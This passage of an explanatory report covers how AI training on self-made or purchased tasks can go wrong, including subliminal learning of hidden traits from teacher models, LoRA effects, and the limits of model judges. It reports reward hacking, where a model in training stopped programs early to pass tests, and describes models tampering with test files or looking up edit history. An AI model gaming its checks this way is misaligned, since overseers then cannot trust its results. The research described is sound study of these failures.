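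When a model trains on tasks it generates itself, bad tasks can do more damage than bad grading. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) found that removing the filter on these tasks caused training to collapse irreversibly with every reward the researchers tried. This happened in both Python and a tiny artificial language they built to rule out other explanations.

Human examples also help keep the tasks varied. Yu and colleagues had models write 1,000 tasks each and estimated how many clearly different kinds each set contained. The most varied model produced the equivalent of 12 kinds without examples and 29 when it drew on a whole collection of human-written tasks.

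### Hidden traits from a teacher model

A model that writes training data can pass on hidden traits through subliminal learning, the effect behind the German-speaking backdoor described earlier. In the 2025 study that introduced it, Cloud and colleagues told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal, then fine-tuned a "student" copy of the original model only on lists of numbers that the teacher had written. In one test, the student named the owl as its favourite animal in about 60% of its answers, up from 12% before fine-tuning.

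It is unclear how often subliminal learning happens outside such experiments. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with publicly available models. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that takes less computation because it leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small addition to them. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 parameters, an addition of rank 8 has about 66,000 adjustable numbers instead of 16.8 million. The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when the researchers adjusted all the parameters.

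The effect also depended on the wording around the numbers. A student model trained by a teacher model that favored wolves mentioned them in up to 50.4% of its answers when the test began with the same standard instruction as the training. Without that instruction, the figure was only about 13%, compared with 8.9% for an untrained model given the standard instruction.

Nief and colleagues call the effect a fragile artifact. This is reassuring for developers who adjust every parameter, but less so for the many companies that use LoRA to save money and keep the same instruction in daily use. With one combination of instruction and rank, 97.9% of the answers mentioned wolves. The researchers also could not explain the results for OpenAI's models, because OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning service works. A company that trains one version of a model on another's output should therefore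 test for traits it did not intend to copy, even if the text looks harmless.

### Flawed checks and purchased tasks

Models can also learn to exploit faults in the programs that grade them. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI model in training on programming tasks that learned to stop a program before all the tests had run and still get credit. This worked on many tasks, so training reinforced it.

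Wei and colleagues took two precautions against such tricks. Before grading a repair, their software restores the original test files, in case the model has altered them. It also deletes the project's edit history, where the model could look up the missing code. These precautions only protect against known tricks, so people have to keep looking for new ones.

Creating checks for professional work takes even more human effort, so developers buy tasks and grading rules from firms such as Mercor. 硅星人 describes a collection by the Chinese company UniPat with 3,213 cases from medicine, finance and law. Each case has about 22 grading criteria, for a total of roughly 70,000. Some suppliers buy the emails and records of bankrupt companies to build realistic simulated offices where models can practice. One supplier looks for companies that had about 100 employees at their peak.

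Developers can rework 100,000 purchased examples into 300,000, but they still need new material for each new branch of law or finance. Mercor, which sells such data and so has an interest in a low figure, estimates that leading developers have only 2 to 5% of the data they need. Still, developers keep buying data, which suggests that tasks that models set for themselves have not replaced experts.

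### Work that still needs people

Models are unreliable judges of work that has no exact answer. Yu and colleagues tested nine models on 150 comparisons in which length, formatting or a confident tone could mislead the judge. The models chose the better answer only 36 to 54% of the time, which is about chance or worse. With a checklist of what a good answer should contain, this rose to 64 to 84%. Even with the checklist, such a judge would often reward a model in training for length or tone. Somebody also has to decide what belongs on the checklist, and people may reasonably disagree.

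Long projects are also difficult to grade because their results can take a long time to check. A program can run a test in seconds, but a scientific idea may take years of experiments to confirm, and researchers may learn how to judge it only along the way. Business decisions are hard to grade because old company records show what an employee did but often not why, and a practice office built from them cannot show whether a different decision would have earned more money.

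Practice also cannot supply facts that are missing from both the model and its surroundings. A simulated hospital contains only the side effects its designers knew about. To learn about a new one, a model needs records from real patients, which requires a doctor or nurse to notice the symptom and write it down.
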